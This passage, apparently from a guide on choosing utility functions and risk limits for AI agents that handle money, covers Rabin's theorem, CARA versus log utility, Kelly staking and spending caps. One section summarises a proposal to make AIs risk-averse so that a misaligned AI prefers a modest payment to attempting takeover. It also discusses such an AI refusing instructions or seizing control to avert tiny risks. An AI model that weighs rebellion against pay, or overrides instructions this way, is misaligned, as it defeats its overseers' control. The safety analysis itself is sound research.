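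Rabin anticipated part of this objection by weakening the premise. If someone refuses the $110 bet at every wealth below $300,000, then at $290,000 she must also refuse a coin toss in which she would win $12 million or lose $2,000. Collins notes that the result depends on the width of the range, so refusing the bet at every wealth up to about $11,000 has similarly strange consequences. Log utility avoids them because an agent with log utility refuses the bet only up to a wealth of $1,100. With $10,000, that agent would risk $1,000 on a coin toss for any prize above $1,111.

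Log utility describes people poorly, though. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million. In the survey, 71% turned down a hypothetical coin toss that would win them $550 or lose them $500. An agent with log utility would refuse that toss only if it had $5,500 or less.

Mu and colleagues also show that such refusals are hard to justify under any utility curve. A person's wealth is already uncertain because of investments, health and so on. If this background risk is large enough and independent of the bet, accepting makes her at least as likely as refusing to end up above any given level of wealth. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then accept, even if she is risk-averse. For the $110 bet, a standard deviation of about $2,000 is enough if the background risk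 follows a logistic distribution, which resembles the bell curve but makes large losses more likely. If wealth is instead normally distributed around $100,000 and can't fall below zero, the standard deviation needs to be about $10,500. An investor with $100,000 in an index fund faces a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year.

Mu and colleagues conclude that people who refuse these bets are probably judging each one in isolation, which economists call narrow framing. Rabin and the economist Richard Thaler also point to loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain.

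### Tuning a curve on small refusals

The theorem shows the danger of setting an agent's utility function by watching a principal turn down small bets. Suppose a principal with $100,000 refuses the $110 bet, and the designer chooses a constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) function that is just risk-averse enough to explain the refusal, with a relative risk aversion of about 91. The agent will then refuse to risk $1,000, or 1% of the principal's wealth, on a coin toss for any prize at all. This happens because the formula extends the principal's refusal of one bet at one level of wealth to every other level.

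The principal may refuse for a reason unrelated to the utility of wealth, such as distrust of the odds. If he thinks the coin has only a 47% chance of landing in his favour, he expects the bet to lose money on average, and even a risk-neutral person with that belief would decline. Rabin's argument assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) shows that the argument's extreme predictions need not follow if the probabilities are the decision-maker's own and the value of money to her also depends on which event occurs.

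Inconsistent answers cause another problem. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) illustrates it with two hypothetical people, Anne and Bob. Each chooses several times between a sure $10 and equal chances of $4 or $16, and between similar pairs. Anne takes the sure $10 in 65% of those choices and Bob in 62%. A standard statistical model with CRRA utility fits their choices by giving Anne a relative risk aversion of 0.8 and Bob 0.3. When the stakes triple, the same model predicts that Anne will take the safe option 69% of the time and Bob 74%, even though Anne's estimated risk aversion is higher.

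Sung and Wincelberg prove that such reversals arise for CARA and CRRA functions under a wide range of assumptions about the inconsistency. They recommend other families of functions, for which reversals need not occur. One of these families includes the shifted logarithms ln(W + c), if the designer varies only c between principals.

Answers about small gambles also reveal very little about the utility curve, even when they are honest and consistent. For a principal with $10,000, a coin toss to win or lose $100 has a risk premium of 50 cents under log utility and about $2.50 with a relative risk aversion of 5. Few people could say which is closer to their own view. If the toss is for $5,000, the premiums are about $1,340 and $4,070. A designer should therefore ask about gambles worth at least 10% of the principal's wealth, then check that the fitted curve gives acceptable answers for gambles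 of other sizes.

If the principal still wants the agent to turn down small bets, the designer can add a separate rule, such as a minimum expected gain of $10 per deal to justify the effort of arranging it. The agent then refuses the $110 bet, because its expected gain is only $5, but will still risk $1,000 when the prize is large enough.

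## Limiting the value of very large gains

Logarithmic utility is concave but has no upper bound. Every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, so a large enough prize can provide any amount of it. An agent with logarithmic utility and $10,000 would turn down a certain gain of $1 million for a 1% chance of gaining $10²⁰⁵.

Anyone can promise a prize too large to pay. Suppose a stranger asks an agent with $10,000 for $1,000 now and promises $1 quadrillion later. Under ln W, the agent should pay if it thinks the stranger has more than a 0.41% chance of keeping the promise. If the stranger instead promises a sum with a million zeros, a chance of 1 in 22 million is enough. The stranger can add zeros at will, so to keep refusing, the agent must assign the promise a probability that falls at least as fast as the number of zeros grows.

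### The St Petersburg game

The classic example of this problem is a coin game described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. A player flips a fair coin until it lands tails and wins $2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. The chance of n flips is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected prize. The expected prize is therefore infinite, and a risk-neutral agent would give up everything it has to play once.

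Bernoulli used the logarithm to get a sensible price for the ticket. For someone who owns nothing else, the expected value of ln(prize) is 2·ln 2 = ln 4, so the ticket is worth $4. An agent with $10,000 should pay up to about $14.24, and one with $1 million up to about $20.88.

Log utility makes the expected utility of the St. Petersburg game finite only because the prizes grow slowly enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which the prize is 10 to the power 2ⁿ dollars, so the first four prizes are $100, $10,000, $100 million and $10¹⁶. Measured with base-10 logarithms, their utilities are 2, 4, 8 and 16. The utility doubles with each extra coin flip while the probability halves, so each possible number of flips adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. An agent with log utility and $10,000 would pay all of it for a ticket, although half of all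 tickets win only $100.

The mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in the 1930s that changing the utility function doesn't by itself rule out games of infinite value. If the function has no upper bound, someone can always build such a game from prizes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. If utility never exceeds some number B, a game's average utility can't exceed B either, so no such game exists.

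Lynn, in *Daniel Bernoulli’s Utility*, asks why anyone would limit utility when the supply of dollars is already limited. In his version of the game, the prizes start at $1 and double with each further flip. If they stop doubling at about $2 billion, roughly the largest US lottery jackpot, the expected prize is $16.50, so even a risk-neutral player would put a reasonable value on the game.

His point is a good one for real gambles. If the prizes in the faster-growing game stop at $100 million, the ticket has a 50% chance of paying $100, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 25% chance of $100 million. The log agent is indifferent between buying this ticket and keeping its $10,000, which is bold but hardly absurd. The trouble comes from sums that nobody could pay, and a designer can deal with those by having the agent ignore any part of a promised gain that the other side couldn't plausibly afford.

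Whether the principal's own utility levels off is a separate question. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* (Yass, 2024) suggests that returns generally diminish because an agent does the best things first, and the best things run out. But Yass guesses that human utility becomes linear at the extremes, once people have met their own needs and mostly care about others. A principal who would give a fortune to charity may therefore want a much higher cap than one who would spend it on themselves.

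### Curves that level off

One bounded option is to stay within the CRRA family and raise relative risk aversion R above 1. For any R other than 1, the utility function is

u(W) = W^(1−R) / (1 − R)

With R = 2, utility is −1/W, which rises towards zero as wealth grows but never reaches it. With R below 1, as in Cramer's square root, utility has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logarithm, which lies between these cases, has no bound in either direction.

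Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) utility, u(W) = 1 − e^(−αW), is zero at zero wealth and never exceeds 1. It is also defined for debts of any size. Another option is to cap the logarithm at some wealth M, so that the agent values any larger amount the same as M.

The table compares the four functions for an agent with $10,000. The capped logarithm has M = $1 million, and CARA has α = 0.0001, which gives it the same absolute risk aversion as ln W at this wealth. The fourth column gives the value of a 50% chance of gaining $1 million. The last column gives the smallest chance of an unlimited prize for which the agent would pay $1,000.

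| Utility function | At zero | In debt | Value of a 50% chance of $1 million | Smallest chance worth $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln W | Minus infinity | Undefined | $90,499 | No minimum |
| ln W, capped at $1 million | Minus infinity | Undefined | $90,000 | 2.2% |
| −1/W | Minus infinity | Unusable | $9,804 | 10% |
| CARA, α = 0.0001 | 0 | Falls exponentially | $6,931 | 9.5% |

All three bounded functions protect the agent from a stranger who promises an enormous payoff, but only the capped logarithm does so without losing most of the value of a realistic chance at $1 million. The CARA agent would sell that chance for $7,000, a trade that few principals with $10,000 would want.

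An agent with CARA utility would pay a modest amount for a ticket to either coin game. With α = 0.0001, it would pay at most $13.41 for the original game and about $5,327 for the faster-growing one, whatever its wealth.

The function −1/W gives a debt of $5,000 a utility of +0.0002, which is higher than the utility of any positive amount of wealth, so an agent that applies the formula to negative wealth will try to go bankrupt. With R = 3, owing $5,000 has the same utility as owning $5,000. Near zero, −1/W also makes the dollar-or-cent problem worse, because utility becomes ten times as negative each time wealth drops to a tenth. A designer who uses −1/W needs one of the repairs for low wealth, as with ln W.

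A hard cap has a different fault. Above M, the agent is indifferent to money, so it has no reason to choose the cheaper of two suppliers or to refuse a request to give the surplus away. A smoother version keeps ln W up to M and then continues with

u = ln M + 1 − M/W for W > M

The two pieces meet with the same slope, and the curve keeps rising but never exceeds ln M + 1. Relative risk aversion is 1 below M and 2 above it. With M = $1 million, even an unlimited fortune has no more utility than about $2.72 million has under ln W. The agent with $10,000 would then pay $1,000 for a 1.8% chance of an unlimited prize. A higher M lowers this percentage, so the designer can choose M by asking the principal what chance of such a prize would justify paying $1,000.

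### Log and CARA on the same coin

The clearest difference between log and CARA appears when the agent chooses its own stake. Take the even-money bet that the agent wins 60% of the time. If it stakes s dollars, its expected utility under CARA is

1 − e^(−αW)·(0.6·e^(−αs) + 0.4·e^(αs))

Wealth appears only in the factor outside the brackets, so it has no effect on the best stake. The agent minimises the bracket, which gives

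s = ln(0.6/0.4) / (2α)

An agent with exponential utility and α = 0.0001 stakes about $2,027 on an even-money coin flip that it has a 60% chance of winning. An agent with log utility stakes a fifth of its wealth, which is the Kelly stake for this coin.

| Wealth | Stake under ln W | Stake under CARA |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $200 | $2,027 |
| $10,000 | $2,000 | $2,027 |
| $100,000 | $20,000 | $2,027 |
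| $1 million | $200,000 | $2,027 |

With a budget of $10,000, the two agents behave almost identically. With $1,000 left, the CARA agent's optimal stake is still $2,027. If the agent can borrow, a loss leaves the principal $1,027 in debt. Otherwise, it stakes the whole $1,000 and has a 40% chance of losing it all.

If the CARA agent starts with $10,000, can borrow freely and keeps betting, it will go into debt if its losses ever outnumber its wins by five. The probability of this is (0.4/0.6)⁵, or about 13%, whereas the log agent never goes into debt.

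A CARA agent also misses opportunities when it is wealthy. Its expected gain stays at about $405 per bet, even after it has made its first million. Starting with $10,000, it has an average of about $50,500 after 100 bets. The log agent has a median of $74,900 and an average of $505,000 after the same number of bets.

A designer could reset α to 1/W before each decision. The CARA agent would then stake about 20.3% of its current wealth each time and behave much like the log agent on this coin. But it would again need an up-to-date figure for W, and it would judge long plans by a value of α it would later discard. For money that compounds, the logarithm with a high cap is simpler.

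### Why Forethought recommends CARA for an AI's own money

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from the research organisation Forethought, recommends CARA for a different purpose. It proposes that developers train AI systems to be risk-averse about their own resources, such as money or computing time that a company pays them. It defines wealth as the AI's net worth plus the present value of the payments it will receive. This excludes the principal's money.

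The reason for limiting the value of very large gains is safety. An AI whose goals differ from its developers' might consider trying to seize control, with some chance of success. If it valued resources linearly, only an enormous payment could be as attractive as the attempt, but if its utility levelled off early, it would prefer a modest payment that it expected to receive.

In their main example, α is 0.01 and W is in dollars. A rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing the AI an arbitrarily large fortune and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. Cooperation has a 51% chance of bringing a payment of x dollars and otherwise brings nothing. Since even an unlimited fortune has a utility of at most 1, the AI cooperates if

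0.51·(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This simplifies to x > 100·ln 51, so $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day has the same present value.

The calculation depends heavily on which outcome is more likely. The necessary sum rises only to about $622 if the chance of payment falls to 50.1%, but no payment works if it falls to 50%. The argument therefore doesn't cover an AI that is nearly certain of succeeding, and its authors accept this. They hope to buy useful safety research from weaker systems before such an AI exists.

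CARA utility's upper bound makes this arrangement possible. Under log utility, a large enough fortune would always outweigh the payment. In Rabin's theorem, the same property is a sign of a problem, because a CARA agent never risks more than ln 2/α on a fair coin toss, whatever the prize. With α = 0.01, this limit is about $69. Forethought wants an AI that turns down huge prizes, so it finds the property useful, but it admits that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of everything seems unwise by human standards.

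A CARA agent also doesn't become bolder as its savings grow, and independent background risk doesn't change its choices either. Let X be the result of the decision and Y the background risk. Then

E[e^(−α(X+Y))] = E[e^(−αX)]·E[e^(−αY)]

The second factor is the same for every option, so Y can't change their ranking. Log utility lacks this property. Suppose an unrelated coin toss is about to add $5,000 to the wealth of an agent with $10,000 or take $5,000 away. On the 60% coin, its best stake under ln W falls from $2,000 to about $1,190. The CARA agent's stake stays at $2,027. (Among risk-averse agents that maximise expected utility, only those with CARA ignore background risk in this way.)

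CARA is easy to reward accurately because a CARA agent's choices between gambles don't depend on its wealth. Suppose a trainer offers an AI either $40 for sure or a 50% chance of $100. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 values the gamble at about $38, so it should take the $40 however much it owns. A log agent should take the gamble only if it has more than $80. To reward a log agent accurately, the trainer would have to know how much the AI thinks it owns, what it expects to earn later, and whether it counts the money of other copies of itself.

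### Long runs and many copies

Another advantage of CARA is that repeating a bet does not make an agent more willing to take it. Many risk-averse agents would refuse a favourable bet once but accept a long series of similar bets. An AI with such preferences might therefore decide to take a risk if it expected to face the same choice many times, or knew that many copies of it were facing the choice. A CARA agent that refuses a bet at one level of wealth refuses it at all levels, so by Samuelson's 1963 result, it also refuses a series of independent bets of the same kind.

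CARA agents also satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which protects them from a counterparty who tries to drain their money through a cycle of trades. *Risk-Averse AIs* concludes that an AI with these preferences would have little reason to abandon them on reflection.

Stability is useful in an AI that might otherwise rebel, but it can be expensive in one that manages a firm's money. In the earlier example, a firm has $1 million and 100 agents, each offered an independent deal that gains $9,000 or loses $6,000. An agent with α = 0.0001 values its deal at about minus $1,083. Under CARA, the values of independent deals add up, so all 100 are worth about minus $108,300. The agent would pay that much to avoid the whole package, even though the package has only a 1.8% chance of losing money.

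If the designer sets α to 0.000001 instead, which matches log utility over the firm's $1 million, every agent accepts. The agents need no record of what the others have done as long as the deals are independent. If the deals share a cause, CARA agents need the shared record as much as log agents do.

### How large α should be

A very small α leaves an agent almost risk-neutral in everyday decisions. In a second example from *Risk-Averse AIs*, α is 0.000001, and the AI is indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a 50% chance of $2,001, a risk premium of only 50 cents. It is more cautious at higher stakes. In the rebellion example, it would choose a 51% chance of about $3.9 million over a 50% chance of any amount, however large. The payment is 10,000 times as large as before because α is 10,000 times smaller.

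A large α keeps payments low but can make the AI prefer stealing a small amount to cooperating. Suppose the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α = 0.01, the expected utility is about 0.50 for cooperating and 0.09 for stealing, so the AI cooperates. Once α exceeds about 0.072, the first $10 provides so much of the maximum utility that the AI tries to steal it.

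The same thing can happen with honest choices about the principal's money. An agent with too high an α would choose a guaranteed $10 discount over a very likely saving of several hundred dollars. A designer can detect this by testing the agent on choices between small sure gains and larger uncertain ones, as well as on large losses.

### Paying a cautious agent to act risk-neutrally

An agent can be cautious about its own pay and still take the risks its principal wants. Traders, for example, are usually risk-averse about their own wealth, so fund managers design bonuses that make risky trades attractive enough for them to take.

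With CARA utility, the right bonus has an exact formula. *Risk-Averse AIs* derives it in an appendix on training, where it converts each reward into a payment. The same algebra works for profit. Let G be the principal's profit from a decision, P the agent's pay, and β a small positive constant. If the agent starts with nothing, choose P so that its utility is proportional to the profit:

1 − e^(−αP) = βG

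Solving for the payment gives

P = −(1/α)·ln(1 − βG)

The agent's expected utility is now β times the expected profit, so it ranks decisions exactly as a risk-neutral principal would.

If α = 0.01 and β = 0.00001, a profit of $10,000 earns the agent $10.54, and a profit of $21,000 earns it $23.57. Pay rises faster than profit to make up for the agent's diminishing marginal utility of money. A sure profit of $10,000 gives the agent an expected utility of 0.100, and a 50% chance of $21,000 gives it 0.105, so it takes the gamble. If the principal paid a flat commission of 0.1%, the agent would take the sure profit instead.

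When the principal loses money, the formula gives a negative payment, so the agent pays a fine. If the principal loses $10,000, the fine is about $9.53.

The same formula can give the agent other attitudes to the principal's money. For example, if the designer replaces G with the change in the principal's utility, ln W, the agent acts as a log investor on the principal's behalf but still has CARA preferences over its own pay.

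The payments have to grow as the agent saves. If it already has A dollars, the rule (ignoring discounting) becomes

P = (1/α)·ln(1/(1 − βG·e^(αA)))

For an agent with $100, the payment for a $10,000 profit rises to $31.72. The formula also stops working when βG·e^(αA) reaches 1, so it only covers profits below $100,000 for an agent with no savings and below about $36,800 for one with $100. The designer therefore has to cap both the profit that counts and the agent's savings, and choose β small enough that βG·e^(αA) stays below 1 when both are at their caps.

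### Objections to the proposal

An AI that is risk-averse about its own money can still take risks with a company's money, because the company can set the AI's payment rule to produce whatever attitude to risk it wants. This answers much of the critics' objection that useful work requires taking risks with resources, especially for an AI that helps to run a large company.

But under this rule, the principal can reward only what it can measure. A trading profit is easy to measure, but the quality of a research plan may be unclear for years, so an agent that works only for pay could supply something that merely looks good. Proposed remedies include audits, a second AI that criticises the work, and payment after the results are known. In the example with α = 0.01, delaying the payment by five years raises the necessary sum from $394 to about $633. Delay therefore costs little if the agent still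 believes it will be paid. For most purchases, the principal learns the outcome soon enough for delayed payment to work.

Small payments might also let outsiders buy the agent's loyalty. The reply is that a CARA agent cares more about whether it will receive the money than about the amount. If it thinks its employer has a 51% chance of paying $394 and an outsider has at most a 50% chance of paying, the outsider can't win it over by offering more. This protects an employer with a good record of paying, but gives less protection to a firm whose purchasing agent deals every day with reliable suppliers, any of whom could add a small bribe to the agent's wages. A firm can avoid this conflict by not giving the agent money of its own, if it has no other reason to do so.

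The most serious difficulty for a spending agent is how CARA utility treats large losses. The utility can't rise above 1, but it falls exponentially as debt grows. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI with α = 0.01 values blue paperclips and equally dislikes red ones. It gives up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI with the same utility function over dollars would turn down a near-certain fortune to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of owing $2,000.

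Such an AI might refuse any instruction that slightly raises the risk of disaster, or even try to seize control to prevent one. Forethought replies that the AI would value softening a disaster almost as much as preventing it. With α = 0.01, an extra $394 removes about 98% of the disutility of owing $2,000. The AI should still cooperate if cooperation is more likely to bring that payment than rebellion is to succeed.

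They concede that this doesn't settle every case. If an instruction multiplied a tiny risk of disaster by 1,000, the AI would obey only if it were more than 99.9% sure that it could spend its pay in a disaster. They therefore advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximising human welfare without constraints.

The reply doesn't help an agent that applies CARA to the principal's own wealth, because the agent's pay doesn't reduce the principal's debts. If α = 0.0001 and the principal has $10,000, the agent would refuse any deal with more than about a one-in-60,000 chance of leaving the principal $100,000 in debt, even if the deal were otherwise certain to bring unlimited wealth.

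A designer can repair this by replacing the exponential with a straight line below zero:

u = αW for W < 0

The line meets the CARA curve with the same slope, so the whole function is still concave and bounded above. The utility of owing $100,000 is now −10 instead of about −22,000, so the agent accepts the deal if the chance of that debt is below about 3.3%.

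## Smaller stakes and hard limits when probabilities are uncertain

An agent computes expected utility from its own probabilities, so any error in them carries over into its decisions with any utility function. Logarithmic utility protects the agent only against losses it considers possible. If the agent is certain of winning an even-money bet, the Kelly stake is its entire budget, and it goes broke if it loses.

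### A five-point error in the odds

Suppose an agent believes that it wins an even-money bet 60% of the time, but the true figure is 55%. It stakes 20% of its wealth, and its log growth per bet is

0.55·ln 1.2 + 0.45·ln 0.8 ≈ −0.0001

A stake of 10% would have given

0.55·ln 1.1 + 0.45·ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0050

After 100 bets, an agent that started with $10,000 has a median of about $9,860 at the 20% stake and $16,500 at the 10% stake. It had expected a median of $74,900 at the 20% stake. Thorp showed in his 1971 paper that even a favourable bet has a critical stake, above which wealth tends to zero with probability 1. For a 55% coin the critical stake is about 19.9%, so the 20% stake is just above it.

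The agent won't be able to detect the mistake quickly from its results. If it wins 55 of its first 100 bets, it is only about one standard deviation short of the 60 it expected. A gap of five percentage points doesn't reach two standard deviations until the agent has made nearly 400 bets.

Overbetting is more dangerous than underbetting. If a coin's true chance of winning is 60%, doubling the Kelly stake wipes out the growth, while halving it reduces growth by only a quarter. On a favourable bet, growth is never negative at a stake below Kelly's.

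Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, simulated an investor who divides $1,000 between US shares and Treasury bills for 40 years. The Kelly stake required borrowing about 53 cents for every dollar of the investor's own money. At about half that stake, 2,276 of 3,000 runs ended above $10,000, and the worst ended at $701. At about one and a half times the Kelly stake, only 1,375 runs ended above $10,000, and the worst ended more than $100 million in debt. Average wealth was still 29 times higher at the larger stake, because a few runs made enormous gains.

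Ziemba and MacLean cite an earlier finding that, for log investors, errors in the estimated average return matter about 100 times as much as errors in covariances and over 30 times as much as errors in variances. A designer with limited time should therefore use it to check the agent's estimate of its average return.

### When doubt justifies a smaller stake

Under log utility, uncertainty about the probability of winning, p, is not in itself a reason to stake less. Expected log growth is linear in p, so an agent that considers 55% and 65% equally likely has the same expected log growth at every stake as one that knows p is 60%, and the best stake for both is 20%.

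The case for staking less depends on estimates being too high more often than too low. Thorp (2006), in a handbook chapter on the Kelly criterion, argues that this is likely in financial markets. A trading rule found by searching past data may have worked by luck, and one that really works attracts other investors, who compete away the profit. An agent that examines thousands of deals and takes the most promising will also tend to pick the ones it has overrated.

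The table follows Thorp's analysis of what happens when the true edge differs from the estimate. It gives growth as a multiple of the growth the agent expects from its full Kelly stake.

| Stake, as a multiple of the estimated Kelly stake | True edge is half the estimate | Estimate is correct | True edge is 1.5 times the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

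Thorp recommends a stake between half the estimated Kelly stake and just below the full amount. Betting half gives up a lot of growth if the agent underestimated its edge, but it still makes money if the edge is only half as large as estimated.

For a single win-or-lose bet, staking a fraction of the Kelly amount is equivalent to distrusting one's own probability. Let q be the probability at which the bet breaks even, which is 1/(1 + b) at net odds b. The Kelly stake can then be written as

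f = (p − q)/(1 − q)

Multiplying f by c gives the full Kelly stake for a probability of q + c(p − q), which lies between the break-even probability q and the agent's own estimate p. Half the Kelly stake on the coin is therefore the full Kelly stake for an agent that believes its chance of winning is 55%.

The designer can use this to choose c from the agent's record. If the even-money bets that the agent rated at 60% have won 57% of the time, c should be about 0.7. The record has to be long, since the standard error of the win rate is still about 2.5 percentage points after 400 bets.

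### Fractional Kelly in continuous time

Bettors also cut their stakes because Kelly stakes feel too large. The forum post *Never Go Full Kelly* observes that a fifth of one's net worth seems a lot to bet on an event with only a 60% chance. Staking a fixed fraction c of the Kelly amount is called fractional Kelly. Its effects have simple formulas if wealth changes continuously.

Suppose an investment has an average return of m per year with variance s², and the agent keeps a share f of its wealth in it. Its log growth rate is

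g(f) = m·f − s²f²/2

This is highest at f = m/s², the Kelly stake. An agent that stakes c times this amount gets c(2 − c) of the maximum growth. In the same model, Thorp's formula for the chance that wealth ever falls to a fraction x of its starting value becomes

x^(2/c − 1)

An agent that bets the full Kelly stake has a one-half chance of ever falling to half its starting budget, and betting half that stake cuts the chance to (1/2)³, or one eighth.

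| Fraction of the Kelly stake | Growth kept | Chance of ever falling to half | Chance of ever falling to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 31% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |

The first reductions are cheap, because growth is almost flat near its maximum while the risk of a large fall drops quickly. Half stakes also shorten the wait for a reliable profit. For an investor whose Kelly growth rate is 10% a year, a 98% chance of being ahead takes 80 years at the full stake and about 36 at half. (Thorp gives 26.7 years, which leaves out the slower growth.)

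The model assumes that prices never jump, that the agent can adjust its position at every moment without cost or tax, and that money held back earns no interest. It also assumes that m and s are constant and that the agent knows them. If the true edge is half the estimate, an agent that thinks it is staking half the Kelly amount is actually staking the full Kelly amount. Its chance of ever losing half its wealth is 50%, not 12.5%. An agent that stakes the full estimated amount has no growth and is certain to lose half its wealth at some point.

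The benefit is similar when wealth changes in jumps. In Ziemba's simulation of 700 bets, the half-Kelly bettor finished with more than half the starting money in 99% of runs, compared with 91.6% for the Kelly bettor. However, the half-Kelly bettor's median final wealth was less than half the Kelly bettor's.

### Which utility function the fraction matches

In the continuous model, an agent with constant relative risk aversion R stakes 1/R of the Kelly amount. Half Kelly therefore corresponds to R = 2, or utility −1/W, and quarter Kelly to R = 4. Ziemba and MacLean describe the economist John Maynard Keynes, who managed a Cambridge college's endowment, as roughly an 80% Kelly investor, which corresponds to R = 1.25.

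The match is exact when returns are lognormal, as in the continuous model, and close for the 60% coin, on which an agent with R = 2 stakes 10.1% instead of 10%. But it can fail badly for a bet that nearly always wins and occasionally loses everything. Ziemba gives the example of an investment that usually doubles but has a 1% chance of total loss. Half the Kelly stake is about 49% of wealth, while an agent with utility −1/W would stake 80%.

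How the designer should reduce the stake depends on the reason for reducing it. If the principal dislikes risk and the probabilities are reliable, the utility function gives the right stake. If the 1% is a guess, staking half the Kelly amount is safer, because half of the agent's wealth is never at risk, however wrong the guess is.

### Limiting the chance of a large fall

A principal may find it easier to say how large a fall in wealth they could accept than to choose c or R. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, build this into the choice of stakes. Let G be the factor by which one round of bets multiplies wealth. The principal chooses a floor α, as a share of starting wealth, and the largest acceptable probability β of ever falling below it. The agent should then

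maximise E[ln G], subject to P(lowest wealth < α) < β

No general method solves this problem efficiently, as far as Busseti and colleagues know. They replace the probability with a stricter condition that standard software can handle:

maximise E[ln G], subject to E[G^(−λ)] ≤ 1, where λ = ln β / ln α

The quantity W^(−λ) starts at 1 and, if the condition holds, doesn't rise on average from one round to the next. A positive quantity with these properties has less than a β chance of ever exceeding 1/β. If wealth ever fell below α, W^(−λ) would exceed α^(−λ), which is 1/β, so wealth has less than a β chance of ever falling below α.

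In utility terms, the condition means that an agent with relative risk aversion 1 + λ would be at least as happy to take the bets as to refuse them. The solution is therefore the set of stakes that a log investor likes best among those this much more cautious agent wouldn't refuse.

If an agent has $10,000 and its principal will accept at most a 10% chance of ever falling below $7,000, then λ is about 6.46 and the agent can stake at most 5.4% of its budget on the 60% coin. At that stake, the budget grows at less than half the maximum rate. The same λ also limits the chance of ever falling below $5,000 to about 1.1%.

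For a single win-or-lose bet, the constrained stake is always the Kelly stake or a fraction of it. With several bets, the solver can also change how the money is divided among them. Busseti and colleagues tested 19 simultaneous bets with 100 possible outcomes, using the same floor of 70%. With Kelly stakes, wealth fell below the floor within 100 rounds in about 40% of simulations, and log growth was 0.062 per round. When stakes were small enough to reduce that share to about 10%, log growth was 0.047 with constrained stakes and about 0.035 with fractional Kelly. In another test, with returns more like those of a financial portfolio, the two methods did equally well.

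*Risk-Constrained Kelly for Mutually Exclusive Outcomes* (Long, 2026) applies this constraint to bets on one event, such as a horse race, for any CRRA function. Bookmakers normally set prices so that backing every horse costs more than the guaranteed payout. Long proves that in such a market, under a standard condition on the odds, the constraint changes how much the bettor stakes but not which horses are worth backing. The designer can therefore adjust the principal's tolerance for losses without changing which outcomes the agent bets on.

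The guarantee still depends on the accuracy of the agent's probabilities. At the same 5.4% stake, if the coin wins 55% of the time instead of 60%, the upper limit on the chance of falling below $7,000 rises from 10% to about 38%.

### What each hard limit controls

Some hard limits use only amounts that a program can read from an order or an account balance, so they don't depend on probabilities.

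| Limit | What it controls | Depends on the agent's probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per transaction | The loss from one bad decision | No |
| Cap per period | The total loss before someone can review the spending | No |
| Maximum drawdown, enforced on actual losses | The loss from a long run of bad decisions | No |
| Maximum probability of ruin | How often the strategy may end in ruin | Yes |
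| Conditional value at risk | The average loss in the worst cases | Yes |

A spending cap limits losses only if the agent can't lose more than it pays. A contract with a $100 deposit and a possible $20,000 penalty should therefore count as $20,000 toward the cap.

A maximum drawdown rule stops the agent once its wealth has fallen by a set amount. If the rule only checks wealth after each order, an agent with $7,100 and a floor of $7,000 could place a $500 order and end up with $6,600. The rule should therefore block any order that could take wealth below the floor.

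The designer also has to decide where to measure the fall from. If the floor stays at 70% of the original $10,000, an agent that has grown its account to $50,000 can lose $43,000 without breaking the rule. Measuring from the highest wealth so far protects those gains, but an agent that keeps staking the same share of its wealth will eventually hit any such limit. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) considers limits on the expected maximum drawdown and conjectures, based on simulations with two coins, that the permitted stakes form a convex set, which would make the best ones easy to compute.

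To set a maximum probability of ruin, the designer first needs to define the balance below which the agent can no longer act. If the smallest possible order is $500, an agent that starts with $10,000 is ruined once its balance falls below $500. In the continuous model, the probability of this is about 5% at the full Kelly stake and 0.01% at half that stake.

At the 99% level, conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. For the contract with a 99.9% chance of earning $20 and a 0.1% chance of losing $9,900, value at risk at the 99% level shows no loss, because the chance of losing money is below 1%. CVaR is $972, because the worst 1% of cases combines the 0.1% chance of losing $9,900 with a 0.9% chance of earning $20. A CVaR limit of $500 would block the contract.

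But if the true chance of disaster is 1%, CVaR is $9,900, and an agent that believed it was 0.1% would have reported less than a tenth of that. Investors' estimates are especially likely to be wrong in a crisis. Ziemba and MacLean warn that correlations between investments approach 1 when markets turn suddenly from good to bad.

### Utility or limits?

The best argument for simple caps is that they limit losses even when the agent is badly wrong. An agent that gives itself a 99% chance of winning an even-money bet has a Kelly stake of 98% of its budget. With a $500 cap on each bet, it can lose at most $500 on that bet, whether its confidence comes from a programming error, bad data or a dishonest seller. A principal can also check afterwards whether the agent kept to the cap, which is much easier than checking whether its probability was accurate.

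Caps are crude, though, because they limit an order's price regardless of its expected gain. A cap of $1,000 allows a $1,000 order with an expected gain of $20 but blocks a $1,001 order with an expected gain of $50,000. A utility function weighs the price against the expected gain.

A cap also doesn't determine how much the agent should stake below it. A risk-neutral agent with a $500 cap stakes $500 on the 60% coin whether it has $100,000 or $1,000. If it starts with $1,000 and keeps staking $500, it has a 44% chance of going broke. With $1,000, an agent with log utility would cut its stake to $200.

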